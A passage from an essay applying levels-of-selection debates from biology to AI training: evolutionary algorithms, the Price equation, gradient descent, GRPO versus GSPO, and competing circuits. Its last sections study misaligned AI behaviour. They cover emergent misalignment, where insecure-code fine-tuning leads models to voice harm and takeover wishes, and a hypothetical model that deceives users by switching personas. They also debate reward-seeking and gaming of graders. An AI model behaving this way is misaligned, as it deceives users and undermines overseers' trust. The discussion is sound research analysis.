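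Even in AlphaEvolve, the evaluator may measure something the evolved program produces. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods, and the evaluator scored that program by the methods it found.

AlphaEvolve's database also draws on "island" models, which keep several populations partly separate. Its predecessor, FunSearch, regularly cleared the half of its islands whose best programs had the lowest scores, and restarted each with a program from a surviving island. The system scored individual programs, but whole islands also died out and were recolonised, much like Wade's vials.

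### Redescribing the results

A realist can argue from these cases that levels of selection are causes. On the interventionist account, something is a cause if changing it changes the result, and experimenters got a different result when they changed the level of selection. But they directly changed a breeding rule, a housing plan, a method of transfer or some lines of code. A conventionalist can accept that all of these are causes and still describe the selection as acting on individuals.

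In Muir's cages, for example, a hen's chance of breeding depended on how well her whole cage did. The breeder's rule was part of her environment, just as a predator would be in the wild. A gene that made hens attack their companions reduced its carriers' own chances of breeding, so it became rarer. If the breeder takes the same number of offspring from every hen in a chosen cage and none from those in a rejected cage, we can calculate each hen's fitness from her cage's fitness, and vice versa. The hen-level and cage-level descriptions also give the same predictions about what would happen if the breeder changed the rule.

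Wade's beetle experiment can also be described in terms of individual beetles. A biologist can count how many descendants each beetle leaves over several rounds and treat the population size of its vial as part of its environment. The group description is natural because vials founded other vials, but one can still follow the beetles instead, just as one can follow a zebra's cells.

The conventionalist does have to count a great deal as part of the environment. An account that considered only a hen's own laying would predict that breeding from the best layers always improves the flock, and the indirect effects in the quail show why this can fail. To predict the response to selection, breeders need to know which animals share a cage, how they affect each other and what rule decides which of them breed, in line with Lloyd's objection to gene-level accounts. Companions also mattered in a later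 case with pigs. Muir says that a pig-breeding company had great success with group selection, but that new owners discarded the lines because the pigs lost fights when mixed with others. Peaceful behaviour had helped pigs whose companions were also peaceful.

The experiments settle two disputed claims. First, groups can differ heritably enough to respond quickly to selection, even when selection within them works in the opposite direction. Second, whether a group's success is a by-product is a question of fact. Lines of bacteria improved in both regimes, but better cell growth could explain the improvement in only one. Changing the vocabulary cannot remove this difference, although a conventionalist can state it in terms of cells by asking which kinds of cell leave more descendants after several cycles.

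The algorithms show that knowing more about the mechanism would help little with the remaining questions. SANE's code scores networks and copies neurons, and a version that copied whole networks would be a different program with different results. Yet a realist can say that SANE selects networks and so changes which neurons are common, while a conventionalist can say that it selects neurons in an environment of other neurons. They agree about every line of the code and would predict the same result from any change to it.

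## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Programs that breed neurons or rewrite code keep a population and copy some of its members. Gradient descent, which trains nearly all large neural networks, keeps one set of parameters and repeatedly adjusts it. It resembles selection in that the adjustments favour whatever lowers the loss, and one equation can describe both processes. But a network in ordinary training does not compete with other networks, so there may be no level at which competition happens.

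### From the Price equation to a training step

The most general argument for treating the two alike comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts with a population whose members each have a value θ, which could be an animal's running speed or a parameter of a network. If we scale fitness so that its average is 1, and write θ̄ for the mean of θ, the Price equation becomes

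```
Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)
```

Frank rewrites the covariance, which is the part due to differences in fitness, using a regression of fitness on θ. If the regression line has slope *f*, then *w* equals a constant plus *f*θ plus an error that is uncorrelated with θ, so

```
Cov(w, θ) = Var(θ) × f
```

The mean therefore moves further when fitness depends more steeply on θ and when the members differ more from one another. With several parameters, **f** is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, measured with the others held fixed. The variance becomes a table, **M**, of the variance of each parameter and the covariance of each pair. Frank calls **f** the force and **M** the metric.

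Frank calls the transmission term, E(*w*Δθ), the bias, **b**. In machine learning, it includes momentum, which pushes parameters further in the direction they have recently moved, and a common adjustment that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Adding random noise, ξ, which averages zero, gives what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

```
Δθ = M f + b + ξ
```

Frank gets from a population to ordinary training by letting the members' values move closer to their mean, so that the regression slope approaches the gradient at the mean. Suppose fitness is a constant minus θ⁴, which has a slope of −4 at θ = 1. The line through two members at 0.9 and 1.1 has a slope of −4.04, and the line through members at 0.99 and 1.01 has a slope of −4.0004. In the limit, only one parameter vector remains (a list with one value for each parameter), and **f** is the gradient of fitness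 there.

The variance goes to zero in this limit. It falls from 0.01 for the first pair to 0.0001 for the second, which makes the step about a hundred times smaller, and a population with no variance does not move. At this point Frank replaces the covariances with a metric from another source. He justifies this by saying that **M**, **f**, **b** and ξ are enough to calculate the change, wherever they came from.

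| Process | What M is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | Differences among the members |
| Gradient descent | The same learning rate for every parameter | The trainers' choice |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature of the loss | A calculation at the current point |
| Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent | A separate rate for each parameter | A running record of its past slopes |

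The choice of **M** affects which parameters change. Suppose two parameters each have a variance of 0.01 in a population and a covariance of 0.008. Fitness has a slope of −2 in the first parameter and does not depend on the second. Selection changes the first mean by −0.02 and, because of the covariance, the second by −0.016. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* low values of both parameters but selection *for* low values of the first only. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 also changes the first parameter by −0.02 but leaves the second unchanged. Two behaviours can still change together under gradient descent if they depend on the same parameters.

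### One step in common

A simpler case has one parameter, θ, with two values. Half of a population has θ = 0.9 and half has θ = 1.1, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.01. Relative fitness falls by one unit for each unit increase in θ². The values of θ² are 0.81 and 1.21, so the relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. In the next generation, 60% have the lower value of θ and 40% have the higher, so selection has changed the mean by −0.02, to 0.98.

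Now take a single parameter at θ = 1 and use gradient descent to reduce a loss of θ². The slope there is 2, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a step of −0.02, and the parameter also arrives at 0.98. Any population spread symmetrically around 1 with a variance of 0.01 would take the same first step. If we continue under the same rules, with no mutation, the two processes separate:

| Steps | Mean of the population | Variance of the population | Parameter under gradient descent |
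|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.0100 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.0096 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.0085 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.0036 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.0004 | 0.817 |

Selection uses up the variance it depends on. By the tenth generation nearly every member has θ = 0.9, and without mutation the mean cannot fall below that value. Gradient descent continues to move θ towards zero because its learning rate does not shrink.

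This difference does not always separate selection from gradient descent, because a designer can keep a population varied. Frank describes CMA-ES, which samples parameter vectors around a central one, tests each, and moves the centre towards those with the best scores. It also adjusts how widely the next sample spreads, so the search does not stall for lack of variation. CMA-ES therefore combines the rival candidates of natural selection with the control over step size found in gradient descent.

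### How blind mutations follow the gradient

Another argument that gradient descent resembles selection derives the gradient from a model of selection. In the model, each parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, and only one of the two survives to become the next parent. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in any direction, and a mutant's chance of surviving increases with its fitness advantage.

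For every mutation there is an equally likely one that points the opposite way. If the two lie at right angles to the gradient, neither affects fitness, so they survive equally often and cancel out on average. If one of them points towards higher fitness, it survives more often than its opposite. The average of the surviving mutations therefore points exactly along the gradient, even though the process never calculates it. This holds only in the limit of very small mutations, when the relation between parameters and fitness is fixed and mutations do not favour some directions over others. Real organisms satisfy none of these conditions exactly.

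Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, calculated the size of the average step that mutation and selection produce in a neural network. Their program mutates the network by adding a random amount with variance σ² to every parameter. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, so a higher β means it keeps fewer changes that raise the loss. When mutations are small, the average movement per trial is the same as a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

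We can check this with a loss of θ² at θ = 1, with β = 2 and a mutation of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The program always keeps the downward mutation. The upward one raises the loss by 0.21, so the program keeps it with probability 0.657. The average movement is −0.017, while the formula gives −0.02. With mutations of 0.01, the values are much closer: −0.000197 and −0.0002.

Whitelam and colleagues also trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine curve. The program kept only changes that did not raise the loss, which corresponds to a version of gradient descent whose steps are the same length regardless of the slope. Averaging the parameters over 100 separate runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent, with single runs scattered around it. In a smaller network, where the program sometimes kept harmful changes, single runs looked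 little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did resemble it.

Whitelam and colleagues point out that "a population of individuals is not required" for this result. Their program still compares two candidates at every step, the current network and a mutant, and discards one of them, so it is a very small case of selection.

Stochastic gradient descent uses a new batch of examples at each step. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic compare it with programs that try many random changes to one set of parameters and keep the best one. They prove that, on a smooth loss surface with a slope, the best change converges on the step that stochastic gradient descent would take as the number of tries grows without limit and the changes shrink to zero. The proof does not cover programs that combine parameters from separately scored candidates,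 such as genetic algorithms that recombine two parents.

The number of tries matters because random directions are rarely close to the gradient when there are many parameters. A formula from Kucharavy and colleagues gives the chance that a random direction lies within 45 degrees of the gradient as 25% with two parameters, about 15% with three, and less than one in a quadrillion with a hundred. Selection can work without such close matches, since about half of all tiny mutations help at least slightly. But most of each mutation's movement is at right angles to the gradient, and this cancels out only over a very large number of trials, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction at every step.

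The noise in stochastic gradient descent can also move parameters together, whereas the random mutations in these models move them independently. Suppose two parameters have the same slope as each other in every batch of examples, positive in some batches and negative in others. Stochastic gradient descent moves them together each time, even if their slopes average zero over all the examples. This may be a fault of the models rather than a difference from evolution, because weather that changed from year to year could also push two traits up and down together.

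These results are good evidence that selection on small mutations follows the gradient on average. They do not imply that every process that follows a gradient is selection. For example, water runs down the steepest part of a hillside without any competition between drops.

### What a single network lacks

A single parameter vector does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, because there are no other vectors for it to differ from or be fitter than. It closely resembles its previous state after a training step, but only because the same individual has persisted with small changes, not because offspring have inherited traits from a parent.

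We can apply the Price equation directly to one network by treating the network before the step as the only ancestor and the network after it as the only descendant. The covariance between fitness and θ is then zero, because neither varies, and the whole change of −0.02 falls under E(*w*Δθ), the transmission term. For the population with values of 0.9 and 1.1, the covariance is −0.02 and the transmission term is zero. On this literal reading, the change in the network is all transmission and the change in the population is all selection. Frank can put gradient descent under **Mf** only because he has redefined **M** and **f**.

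Frank himself calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says its value lies in the connections it brings out. The law also covers Bayesian inference, in which new evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses. Suppose 0.9 and 1.1 are two equally probable guesses about an unknown quantity, and some data are one and a half times as likely if the first guess is right. The probabilities become 60% and 40%, and the expected value falls from 1 to 0.98. The arithmetic is the same as for the population, although guesses do not reproduce. Fitting the law is therefore weak evidence that a process is selection in the biologists' sense.

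This equivalence is weaker than the one between Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's group and individual descriptions, to which conventionalists might compare it. Their translation works in both directions, while here we can calculate the step from the population but can't work backwards. A movement of −0.02 could come from a variance of 0.01 and a slope of −2, from a variance of 0.02 and a slope of −1, or from a single parameter and a learning rate. Because the step leaves out this much information, the two descriptions are not accounts of the same events.

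We can also distinguish selection from gradient descent by experiment. If we make all the members of a population identical and prevent mutation, selection stops. Gradient descent starts from a single vector and needs no variation among vectors to continue. This differs from the case of the two groups of ten, where the rival accounts predicted the same result for every intervention.

In ordinary training, the computer calculates the slopes of the loss and subtracts to get the next parameters. This step reduces the loss fastest for its length, so we could describe it as selected from a population of all the steps the computer might have taken. But the computer does not try the other steps, so that population exists only in our description. Frank likewise says that for methods that need an average over many parameter vectors, we have to create a set of alternatives and are free to choose how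 to weight them.

Another candidate is the series of positions one network passes through during training. Frank argues that noisy training explores many positions over time, much as a population explores many at once, and this helps explain why noise can free a search from a poor solution. But the positions do not compete, because each has exactly one successor, so none is fitter than another in the sense that matters for selection.

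Ordinary gradient descent, then, does not seem to be a selection process in Lewontin's sense. Many people use "select" more loosely when they talk about training, to mean that a network behaves in some way because that behaviour lowered the loss. This is a causal claim that doesn't require a population. We can still ask, as Sober did about size and colour, whether the training score caused a behaviour or the behaviour was a side effect. But asking this doesn't entitle us to assume a hierarchy of competing units.

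### Why levels need a population

The two-level Price equation divides a change into parts between and within groups, so it needs differences to divide. Suppose we sort the population with values of 0.9 and 1.1 into two groups. The whole change of −0.02 is between groups if one group has all the low values and the other all the high ones, and within groups if each group has half of the low values and half of the high ones. The total change is the same in both cases, but a biologist could tell which division applies by looking at which individuals live together.

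When a single parameter vector moves from 1 to 0.98, the variance is zero both between and within groups. Frank extends his law to a hierarchy by adding a metric and a force for each level, but with a single vector a person has to supply these quantities, so the formula cannot be used to discover a level of selection that the person did not put there.

We therefore have to name a population before we can ask about levels in training. It might be the circuits inside a network, the outputs that a model produces for one prompt, or several models that a company trains and compares. A fact about competition in one of these populations may not hold in the others.

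### Learning inside a larger search

Some training procedures contain a population of networks. Each network learns by itself in an inner loop, and an outer loop determines how the next round of learning begins. The level of selection is much clearer in these procedures, because the program explicitly copies some networks and drops others, though it still matters exactly what it copies.

Frank distinguishes inner learning that is heritable from inner learning that is not. His main example of the non-heritable kind simplifies a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings counts as a success, so a random string has about a one in a million chance of being right. All the others get the same low score, even those with only one bit wrong.

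Each individual then has a period of learning, in which its bits change at random. If it finds the target, it leaves more offspring, but they inherit the string it was born with, not the one it found. Before, only the target string had an advantage. Now strings close to it do too, because they are more likely to reach it during learning, so selection can favour gradual progress towards the target. Suppose an individual gets 100 tries, and on each try every bit of its original string has a 10% chance of flipping, independently of the others. It will find the target 74% of the time if one bit is wrong at the start, 14% if two are, and 1.7% if three are.

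The slope does not extend to every string. A random string typically has about ten wrong bits, and its chance of reaching the target in 100 such tries is less than one in 100 million. So this kind of learning helps a population that already has some strings fairly near the target, or one whose members get far more tries. Biologists call the general idea the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning within a lifetime could affect evolution without being inherited.

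In the heritable kind, the program passes on what the network has learned. In population-based training, for example, several networks train separately by gradient descent, and from time to time the program replaces a weak one with a copy of a strong one, including its trained parameters.

Two networks with one parameter each are enough to compare the kinds. They start at θ = 1 and θ = 0.8, with a mean of 0.9, and their loss is θ². Each takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, which brings them to 0.8 and 0.64. The program scores them after this step, drops the first and makes two copies of the second. Applying the Price equation to the two networks gives:

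| | Learning discarded | Learning passed on |
|---|---|---|
| What the program scores | The trained network | The trained network |
| What it copies | The starting parameter, 0.8 | The trained parameter, 0.64 |
| Change due to selection | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Change due to transmission | 0 | −0.16 |
| Next generation's mean | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Selection between the networks contributes the same amount in both columns. The gradient step appears in the transmission term, and only when the copies inherit it. Frank would describe this as change within a group, but each group here is one network with one value, so there is no selection within it unless someone identifies a population inside the network.

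In Hull's terms, the trained network is the interactor in both columns, since its score decides what the program copies. The replicator is the starting parameter if the program discards the learning, and the trained parameter if it passes the learning on. Over many rounds, this difference changes what the outer loop selects for. Suppose network A starts with a loss of 10 and trains to 2, while network B starts at 4 and trains to 3. The program selects A in both cases. If it discards the learning, A's descendants begin at 10 again, so they succeed only as long as they keep learning well. If it passes the learning on, they begin at 2, and the lineage can succeed because it already has a good solution, even if its members no longer learn quickly. Frank makes a similar distinction between evolving a better learning process and evolving a better response to a particular challenge.

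The inner and outer loops can also optimise different scores. In work by Fernando and colleagues that Frank describes, each network inherited its initial settings, its learning rate and the way it calculated its own performance. It then trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds. The outer loop scored the trained network but copied only what the network had inherited. A way of measuring performance could therefore spread because networks trained on it scored well in the outer loop, even if the outer loop used a different measure.

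Having two loops does not guarantee selection, though. In model-agnostic meta-learning, the program keeps one vector of starting weights. It trains from this vector on a task, calculates how a slight change in the starting weights would affect final performance, and discards the trained weights. It then adjusts the starting weights along that gradient, so the outer loop is gradient descent as well. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, starting points improve because of performance after learning, but here there is only one starting point at a time.

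Frank extends the comparison with group selection to other methods that have a single network in the outer loop. One is the look-ahead optimiser, which lets a fast inner loop run for several steps and then moves a stored set of parameters part of the way towards the result. If the stored value is 1 and the inner loop reaches 0.5, the outer loop might move the stored value to 0.75. Frank compares this outer step to selection between groups, but there is no other group to select against. In deep Q-networks, which learn sequences of actions, one network trains against the predictions of a fixed target network and periodically overwrites it. Frank likens this to the inheritance of acquired traits. That comparison is closer, because the program copies what the first network has learned into the target network, but each target network has exactly one successor, so no selection takes place.

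## What training selects in a neural network

People often say that training selects answers, circuits, policies or personalities, although gradient descent does not copy winners and discard losers. Some of these claims conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions: what receives the score, what the update changes, and what comes in several versions, some of which last while others disappear.

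Reinforcement learning on a language model can reward whole answers while changing the probabilities of individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. A common method subtracts their mean, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, also 0.5, giving "advantages" of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token in the first and last answers more probable, and every token in the other two less probable.

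Here a whole answer gets the score, but the update changes the parameters, which also produce the model's answers to every other question. The program discards the varied answers after the update and keeps a single set of parameters, so nothing in this example both varies and persists as Wade's beetle populations did, unless we look inside the network.

Giving every token in an answer the same advantage is a crude form of credit assignment, but it can still reinforce the useful parts. Suppose the first and last answers include an arithmetic check, while the first and second begin by restating the problem. Checking gets +1 twice, while restating gets +1 and −1, which roughly cancel. SANE scored neurons similarly, by the average score of the networks that included them. But a harmless phrase that appears only in the first answer also becomes more probable, along with the rest of that answer.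 In Sober's terms, the update selects the phrase without selecting for it. Over many batches, such accidents tend to cancel unless the phrase regularly accompanies good answers.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Engineers have argued over whether reinforcement learning should work on tokens or on whole answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), introduced in 2025, both compute advantages as above and assign the same advantage to every token in an answer. They differ in how they correct for answers generated by an earlier version of the model.

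Trainers usually generate a large batch of answers, split it into parts and update the model's parameters after each part. By the later parts, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the old model would write an answer 1% of the time and the current model would write it 2% of the time, the answer counts double.

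For an answer with T tokens and advantage A, the two methods change the parameters in these directions:

```
GRPO:  A × (1/T) × Σ wₜ gₜ
GSPO:  A × (1/T) × Σ s gₜ      where s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)
```

Here gₜ is the direction that makes token *t* more probable, and wₜ is the token's current probability divided by its old one. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, while GSPO weights every token by the geometric mean of the ratios. If an answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.25, 0.80, 1 and 1, GRPO uses these as the weights, while GSPO gives every token a weight of 1 because the product of the ratios is 1. In the first part of a batch, before the model has changed, every ratio is 1 and the two methods make the same update.

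Both methods also use clipping, which ignores samples whose weights have moved too far. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the upper limit at 1.27 for a token under GRPO and at 1.0004 for a whole answer under GSPO. If the third ratio in the example were 1.01, *s* would be 1.0025. If the answer also had a positive advantage, GSPO would drop all of it, while GRPO would still use all four tokens.

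Zheng, Liu and their co-authors at Alibaba argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling. Importance weights are meant to correct an average over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. They think its weights therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make the model collapse irreversibly. They conclude that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar argument.

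The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. With the same amount of computation, GSPO achieved higher training accuracy and better scores on maths and programming tests than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of the tokens. GRPO needed an extra procedure, Routing Replay, which makes the current model reuse the old model's choice of experts. Without it, each update changed about 10% of the experts active for the same answer, and the token ratios fluctuated too much for training to work. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay.

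These results are stronger evidence that GSPO works than that the argument for it is right. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable, so the textbook weight would be about 2.7. GSPO takes the thousandth root of this to keep the weights stable, which gives 1.001. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which removing GSPO's weights and keeping its clipping made little difference to the learning curves. The benefit may come mainly from ignoring whole answers whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled.

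Later work from the same Alibaba team also weakens the claim that the units have to match. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, treat the token-level method as an approximation to the sequence-level one. If each ratio is 1 plus a small number δₜ, then

```
(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T
```

For ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the product is 1.0302 and the approximation is 1.03. For two ratios of 1.5, the product is 2.25 and the approximation is 2. Token-level training can therefore improve the score for whole answers as long as the current model stays close to the one that generated them. In experiments with stale answers, token-level training was stable when it used both clipping and Routing Replay. With fresh answers, removing the token-level weights made training collapse. This shows that the weights can do more than add noise,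 although in this case they corrected for numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's single weight obscures which tokens deserve credit. This objection seems overstated as a comparison with GRPO, whose weights measure how much each token's probability has changed, not whether the token helped. To give tokens different credit, trainers would need to give them different advantages, which the GSPO-token variant allows. *HISPO* (2026) proposes segments of an answer as an intermediate unit. *ACLArena* (2026) still uses GSPO for every stage of training its agents, citing its greater stability in long tasks.

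One method applies the correction and clipping to individual tokens and the other applies them to whole answers, but both score whole answers and update the same parameters. Which correction works better is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much the model has changed between generating an answer and being trained on it.

### Competition between circuits

Circuits are better candidates for a population than answers, because many can exist in one network at once and persist through training. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A network can do this by representing numbers as points on a circle and adding their angles. The numbers can be arranged in different ways, each with its own frequency. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers sit next to each other, while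 at frequency 2 each number is two places on from the last. With 59 numbers there are 29 such circles, and random starting parameters contain faint traces of them all.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the strength of each frequency's circle during training. Usually only three to five survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its rate of survival was 0.85. When they changed the starting parameters by hand, a frequency made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. Because they measured and manipulated strength before training, "the fittest survive" is a prediction here rather than a tautology.

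A surviving circle's contribution to the score also depended on which other circles were present, as an altruist's success depends on its companions. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles the error was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

Circuits in a neural network can compete when only their combined output gets a score. In an invented example, a network has two routes from input to output. Each route multiplies the input by two parameters in turn, and the network adds the results. The input is 1 and the right answer is 1. Both parameters start at 0.2 in the first route and at 0.1 in the second, so the routes contribute 0.04 and 0.01. Gradient descent strengthens both routes until their contributions add up to 1. With small steps, the contributions keep their ratio of four to one and end at 0.8 and 0.2. The first route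 limits the second by reducing the error that drives the growth of both. If we deleted the first route at the start, the second would reach 1 on its own.

Early in training this effect is weak, because the error is close to its initial value whether or not the other route exists. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified network with small starting parameters. Several frequencies grow inside each neuron, each at a rate that depends only on its own state. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out large, with its input and output weights well aligned. The paper calls this competition, but in the early stage removing one frequency would not make another grow faster.

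In their experiments on a network with 512 neurons and 23 numbers, one of the 11 frequencies came to dominate each neuron, but all 11 survived in the network as a whole. The network combines the neurons' outputs, somewhat like counting votes. In an idealised version, the combined outputs for 3 + 8 are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer, 11, 4.75 for each of the wrong answers 6 and 16 (twice 3 and twice 8), and −1 for every other answer. Single neurons give much noisier signals, but the noise cancels out when they are combined because the neurons' circles start at different angles. This variety among neurons comes largely from the random starting parameters, so it is not evidence that training selected groups of neurons for being varied.

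The loss alone does not eliminate the weaker frequencies. Trainers often add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a circuit weakens unless the loss keeps strengthening it. Ding and colleagues found that without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new problems. In a study by He and colleagues, a network first memorised its training examples, and weight decay then removed the losing frequencies from each neuron as performance on new examples improved.

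This is good evidence that parts of a network can compete during training, but it comes from a task whose possible circuits mathematicians can list in advance. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model. The circuits also grow and shrink instead of reproducing, so they resemble a population only if we treat a circuit's strength as its abundance.

### The whole policy

One could say instead that training selects the whole policy, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. In the invented network, neither route received its own score, and any two contributions adding up to 1 would have given the same loss. Weight decay is an exception because it depends directly on the parameters.

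However, knowing a network's policy is not enough to predict how training will change it. Return to the network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, it multiplies every input by 6. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, it does exactly the same. Now train both versions for one step on an input of 1 with a right answer of 8, using the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01:

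| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters before | 2 and 3 | 1 and 6 |
| Output before | 6 | 6 |
| Parameters after | 2.12 and 3.08 | 1.24 and 6.04 |
| Output after | 6.53 | 7.49 |

Two networks with the same policy but different parameters can end up with different policies after training on the same example. In the terms Lloyd and her colleagues used for models of evolution, a description of the policy is therefore not dynamically sufficient. We can use it to predict the network's score, but we need the parameters to calculate the next training step.

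The loss also covers only the situations that come up in training, so two policies that agree there get the same score even if they differ everywhere else. Which one training produces depends on how the network computes its outputs. For language models, one proposal is that it depends on the characters the model can portray.

### Personas

In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). On this view, training a model to give a certain response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way, so we can predict the effect of the training by asking what that character would be like.

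This could explain a surprising result that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models also began to produce text about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. In a related case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave answers in which the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be from that period.

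As an invented example, suppose the model initially treats the Assistant as 98% likely to be honest and 2% likely to be malicious. An honest Assistant inserts a security flaw unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one flawed program, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice from 2% to about 50%. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps as a teaching example, an honest Assistant and a malicious one might both comply 90% of the time. The same program is no evidence of malice in that case, so the probability stays at 2%.

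In inoculation prompting, experimenters keep the insecure code in the training examples but alter the requests so that the user asks for it. The resulting models do not become broadly misaligned. This matters for the levels question because training rewards the same outputs whether or not the user asks for insecure code, so those outputs alone cannot explain why the models turn out differently.

This result does not show that the difference lies in a persona. A model might learn to write insecure code only when someone asks for it, and any theory in which what a model learns depends on context would then predict less effect elsewhere. Marks and colleagues cite more specific evidence from inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger in misaligned versions. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations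 from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced that behaviour.

Sober's distinction is useful here too. If the persona account is right, the training examples strengthen a malicious character because that character makes insecure code more probable. As a side effect, the model then makes hostile remarks more often in ordinary conversation, although no training example contained or rewarded them.

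Marks and colleagues also list evidence that seems to count against their theory. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one contradicted itself several times about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests. People rarely behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is still simulating a human-like Assistant but isn't capable of doing it well, as an author might give a character a false belief by mistake. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour can be explained as a failed simulation.

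Another of their results suggests that training affects more than one character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the model's task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result, and the model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability across many variants. Since the model was continuing the user's words, the Assistant's preferences had either spread to other characters or become preferences of the network as a whole.

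Training might also select a rule for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Trainers reward it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model deceives its users although neither character lies. A tester could try to distinguish the two cases by following the denial with a question about 2022. A lying Alice would know the answer and Bob would not, but the test would fail if the model switched back to Alice for the new question.

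### Reward and the goals of the trained system

Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training a system to get reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A system trained to get pizza would fit this definition if it reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

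Turner's argument rests on what reward does in training. In the formulas for GRPO and GSPO, reward appears only through the advantage, A, which multiplies the update. A positive advantage strengthens whatever computations produced the answer. If the system got the pizza by recognising it and moving towards it, the update strengthens those computations. The update does not also make the system want the reward number that the training program computes, and after training the system may run without any reward.

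Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE and PPO. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems, for example, predict the reward of each possible action and take the one with the highest prediction. An estimate of reward therefore guides their behaviour, although it can be wrong.

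Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs. Success Metrics* distinguishes a state that an agent tries to bring about from a measure of how well it has done. Reward is a success metric for the training program, but whether it is also a target for the trained system is a separate question. The system's target can differ from what training rewards, most clearly once learning stops.

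Reward-seeking could arise even in the methods Turner discusses, if it is one of the computations that training strengthens. Suppose a model is learning a hundred kinds of task. Working out what the grader will accept may raise its reward on all of them, while skill at one task helps only with that task. If answers that use this habit get an average reward of 0.8 and the others get 0.4, the updates will favour the habit. But if the model rarely tries the habit, it may master each task separately before the habit spreads. Turner therefore seems right that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but the argument does not show that it is unlikely.

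### Experiments that separate the answers

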